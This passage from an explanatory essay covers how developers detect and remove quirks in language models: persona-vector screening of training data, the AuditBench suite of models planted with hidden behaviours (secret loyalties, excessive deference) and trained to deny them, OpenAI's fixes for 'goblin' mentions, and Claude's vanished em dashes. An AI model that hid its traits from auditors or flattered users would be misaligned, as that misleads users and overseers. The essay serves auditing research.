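Ideally, a developer would catch a quirk before training on it. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, are meant for this. The researchers have a model answer the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one asking for a trait such as flattery and one asking for its opposite. The trait's vector is the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two.

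To screen a training example, researchers measure how far its answer lies along the vector and subtract the same measurement for the answer the model would have given anyway. A flattering example therefore counts for little if the model is already just as flattering. The average of these differences over a dataset predicted how far fine-tuning would shift a model towards malice, flattery or making things up. In real conversation data, the method also found examples that a language-model filter had missed.

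The developer still has to name the trait beforehand. A vector for playfulness might have flagged the data from OpenAI's Nerdy training, but OpenAI wanted playfulness there. Searching the text for goblins takes less work than using a vector and is more exact.

### Why planted quirks may be easier to find

Researchers test most of these methods on quirks they planted themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't know the right answer. AuditBench, a collection published in 2026, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and did best with those that use other models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that looked good when tested alone didn't help the agent. The agent also found a behaviour more easily when the researchers had planted it by training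 the model on invented documents describing it than when they had used examples of it.

High detection rates on models with planted quirks may not carry over to natural ones. A planted quirk usually comes from a short burst of narrow training, which leaves a strong trace, whereas "goblin" was a by-product of a much larger run that changed thousands of other things. The experimenter also picks a behaviour that is easy to describe and counts a single match as success. Auditors of a new commercial model don't know how many quirks it has, so they can't say what share they have found. The drop from 94% to 63–74% in Pope and colleagues' tests is consistent with detection being harder outside planted cases, although their real changes also differed in kind from the personas.

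Planted quirks are in one respect harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench trained its models to deny their quirks when asked, whereas nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its habit of mentioning goblins.

A fair test would use quirks that developers found by accident and have since explained. For example, an auditor would receive the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 and its predecessor, with no mention of goblins, and report every difference. OpenAI has both models and could run this test.

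### Four remedies

OpenAI used four remedies against the goblins, and they work at different points:

| Remedy | What it changes | Published effect on goblins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | The instructions, at once | None | The habit can return wherever the line is missing |
| Filtering training data | What the next model imitates | None | Misses words that nobody listed |
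| Removing the reward | What the next model gains from the habit | None | Old examples still contain the habit |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Which prompts users can choose | Fewer goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking | Leaves the weights unchanged |

The ban is the easiest to test, because OpenAI published a command that switches it off. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions for Codex, deletes every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. A user could run a few hundred tasks with and without those lines and count how often Codex mentions creatures. The command would also delete any other instructions on those lines, but the comparison would still be better evidence about the ban than anything OpenAI has released.

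A ban can also backfire, since it puts the forbidden words in the model's prompt. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got worse when given a list of character names to avoid. A ban on a handful of creatures is a much simpler instruction, so it may work better.

The filter and the removal of the reward are harder to judge. OpenAI introduced them together, too late for GPT-5.5, so even a successor without any goblins wouldn't show which of the two had worked. Their effects could be separated by training four small models: one with only the filter, one with only the reward removed, one with both measures, and one with neither.

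The feedback loop is a reason to expect the reward to matter more than the fine-tuning examples in the long run. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the goblins from the examples but the reward stays. If each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the word's frequency by 2.7, as in the earlier calculation, the word returns to its old frequency before the end of the third round. If the reward is removed but the examples are not filtered, they sustain the habit but nothing makes it grow. A filter that deleted every creature would also remove legitimate examples, such as most of those about frogs.

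Retiring the Nerdy personality is the only one of the four fixes with a measured result, but it couldn't stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, because that model never had the Nerdy setting.

### Where the em dashes went

The em dash was probably the best-known tic of all, and in Claude it has nearly vanished. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, analysed replies from August and September 2026. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reproduces the results, which Arena posted on X on 26 September:

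| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

The average answer used to contain about seven em dashes, and now there is about one for every three answers, a drop of 95%. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 four days before the post, so the two models may have received different questions, but that couldn't explain such a large drop.

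Graphite found an even larger drop, from 2.92 em-dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Opus 5's rate was five times as high in Arena's data as in Graphite's, presumably because Arena measured chat replies and Graphite measured articles. The rate of a tic therefore means little unless the kind of text is also reported.

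Full stops seem to have replaced many of the missing em dashes and semicolons. At Opus 5's rates, a 481-word answer would contain about ten of these marks and 40 sentences. At Opus 5.5's rates, it contains about one mark and 48 sentences. The loss of about nine marks and gain of eight sentences fit a simple substitution, but these are only averages, and nobody has compared the sentences themselves.

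A quirk's count can also fall because the model has started writing the quirk differently. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a developer's logs in which Opus 5 wrote two hyphens in code comments where other Claude models had written an em dash. A program that searches only for the em dash would record this as an improvement.

Graphite counted 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5, 4% fewer than the 2,666 in Opus 5, which suggests that the newer model has almost as many habits. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human articles did, and "why _ matters" 92 times as often. It wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, but rarely wrote "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used 26 times as often.

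The 4% depends heavily on how Graphite defines a tell. A phrase used at twice the human rate counts as one tell, and so does "this matters", used at 116 times the human rate. If every tell in Opus 5 had fallen from 50 times the human rate to 3 times, the total would not have changed. The disappearance of the em dash doesn't affect the total either, because Graphite counts only words, phrases and frames. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" count as three tells, though most readers would call them one habit.

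The total also lacks a comparison with a single human writer. Graphite compares one model with many people, and a columnist who had written all 9,974 articles would surely overuse hundreds of phrases too. Running the count on one prolific author would show how many tells are normal for one writer. Graphite sells marketing services and benefits from the publicity that a number like 2,548 attracts, but it has released its articles and counts, so anyone can try other definitions.

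Its other measures are more favourable to Opus 5.5. The overall difference between the model's word frequencies and human ones fell by 19%. A score for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement, fell by 37%, although Claude Opus 5 was the judge. GPT-6 Astra's word frequencies were 8% further from human ones than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Does a new tic replace the old one?

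Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, told TechCrunch that developers remove the most obvious tics and others appear, according to Punto Informatico. The fall from 2,666 to 2,548 tells doesn't show how many disappeared and how many were new. It could mean that 118 disappeared and no new ones appeared, or that 1,500 disappeared and 1,382 new ones appeared. The released data would settle this. The figure for "this matters" also doesn't show that the phrase is new, because it compares Opus 5.5 with people, not with Opus 5.

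One way a new tic could follow the removal of an old one is direct substitution. If a model stops using a phrase, it has to use something else instead. Suppose the phrase had filled a share p of the places where it fits, and the alternatives replace it in proportion to how common they already were there. Each alternative then becomes 1/(1 − p) times as common. If p was 50%, they double.

This explanation works well for full stops, but not for "can help you". An eightfold rise would require the removed wording to have filled 87.5% of the places where "can help you" fits, and nobody has identified a phrase that common. It can't be "is genuinely", which has a different grammatical role. More likely, Opus 5.5 had different training data or rewards, which would have given it some new habits even if Anthropic hadn't tried to remove the old ones.

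Developers may also concentrate on the tics people complain about. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), which Graphite later extended to Opus 5.5, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses well-known AI tells 29% less often than human writers do. Yet explanations of what something is not appear 12 times as often in its writing as in theirs. Druck suspects that the companies test for particular tics, but he told Franzen that this was a guess.

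Arena's measurements show the same trend for Claude, with 10 of 12 measures moving in the direction Arena considers better. However, menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports that Opus 5.5 uses cautious words such as "probably" much more often than Opus 5. This may be a fault or an improvement, depending on whether the model is actually unsure, which a word count can't show.

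Removal can also go too far. Opus 5.5 and Astra now use far fewer em dashes than people did before ChatGPT, which is also a distinctive pattern. Graphite's definition of a tell excludes this pattern because it covers only overuse.

### When to leave a quirk alone

Some people like these habits. OpenAI calls the goblins "a delightful or annoying quirk", depending on who you ask, and it offered people who wanted the creatures back a command for switching off the ban. McAllister found some of Claude's bedtime reminders useful. An answer with a playful metaphor may well win a test in which each person reads only one answer.

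A habit that seems harmless in one answer can become tiring when it is repeated. A blogger at slhck.info who works with Claude all day compares its phrases to the speech of a partner one no longer loves. He changed the default prompt after Claude wrote that a hung process "can't wedge the deep-link". Ratings of single answers can't detect this fatigue, because it depends on how many similar answers the same person has already read. A developer could measure it by giving some users a version without the habit for a month and comparing their ratings with other users' ratings in the first week and the last.

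The case for keeping a quirk is strongest when it is harmless, people have chosen it, and they can turn it off. Goblins in an optional playful setting meet all three conditions, at least for people who chose the setting for its humour, but goblins in everyone's coding sessions don't. Telling a user to go to sleep at half past eight in the morning is wrong as well as repetitive, so a user's fondness for it is a weak reason to keep it. The case for keeping flattery is even weaker, since people may like it because it misleads them.

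A developer may also have a reason to keep a harmless quirk for a while, even one nobody likes. "Goblin" is easy to count, and its frequency helped OpenAI find a reward that was affecting conversations it was never meant to affect. If the company had only banned the word in November 2025, the reward would have kept shaping the model, and OpenAI would have lost the easiest way to notice. It makes more sense to find the cause first, using the ban as a temporary fix for users who can't wait, and to keep counting the word in a copy of the model without the ban.
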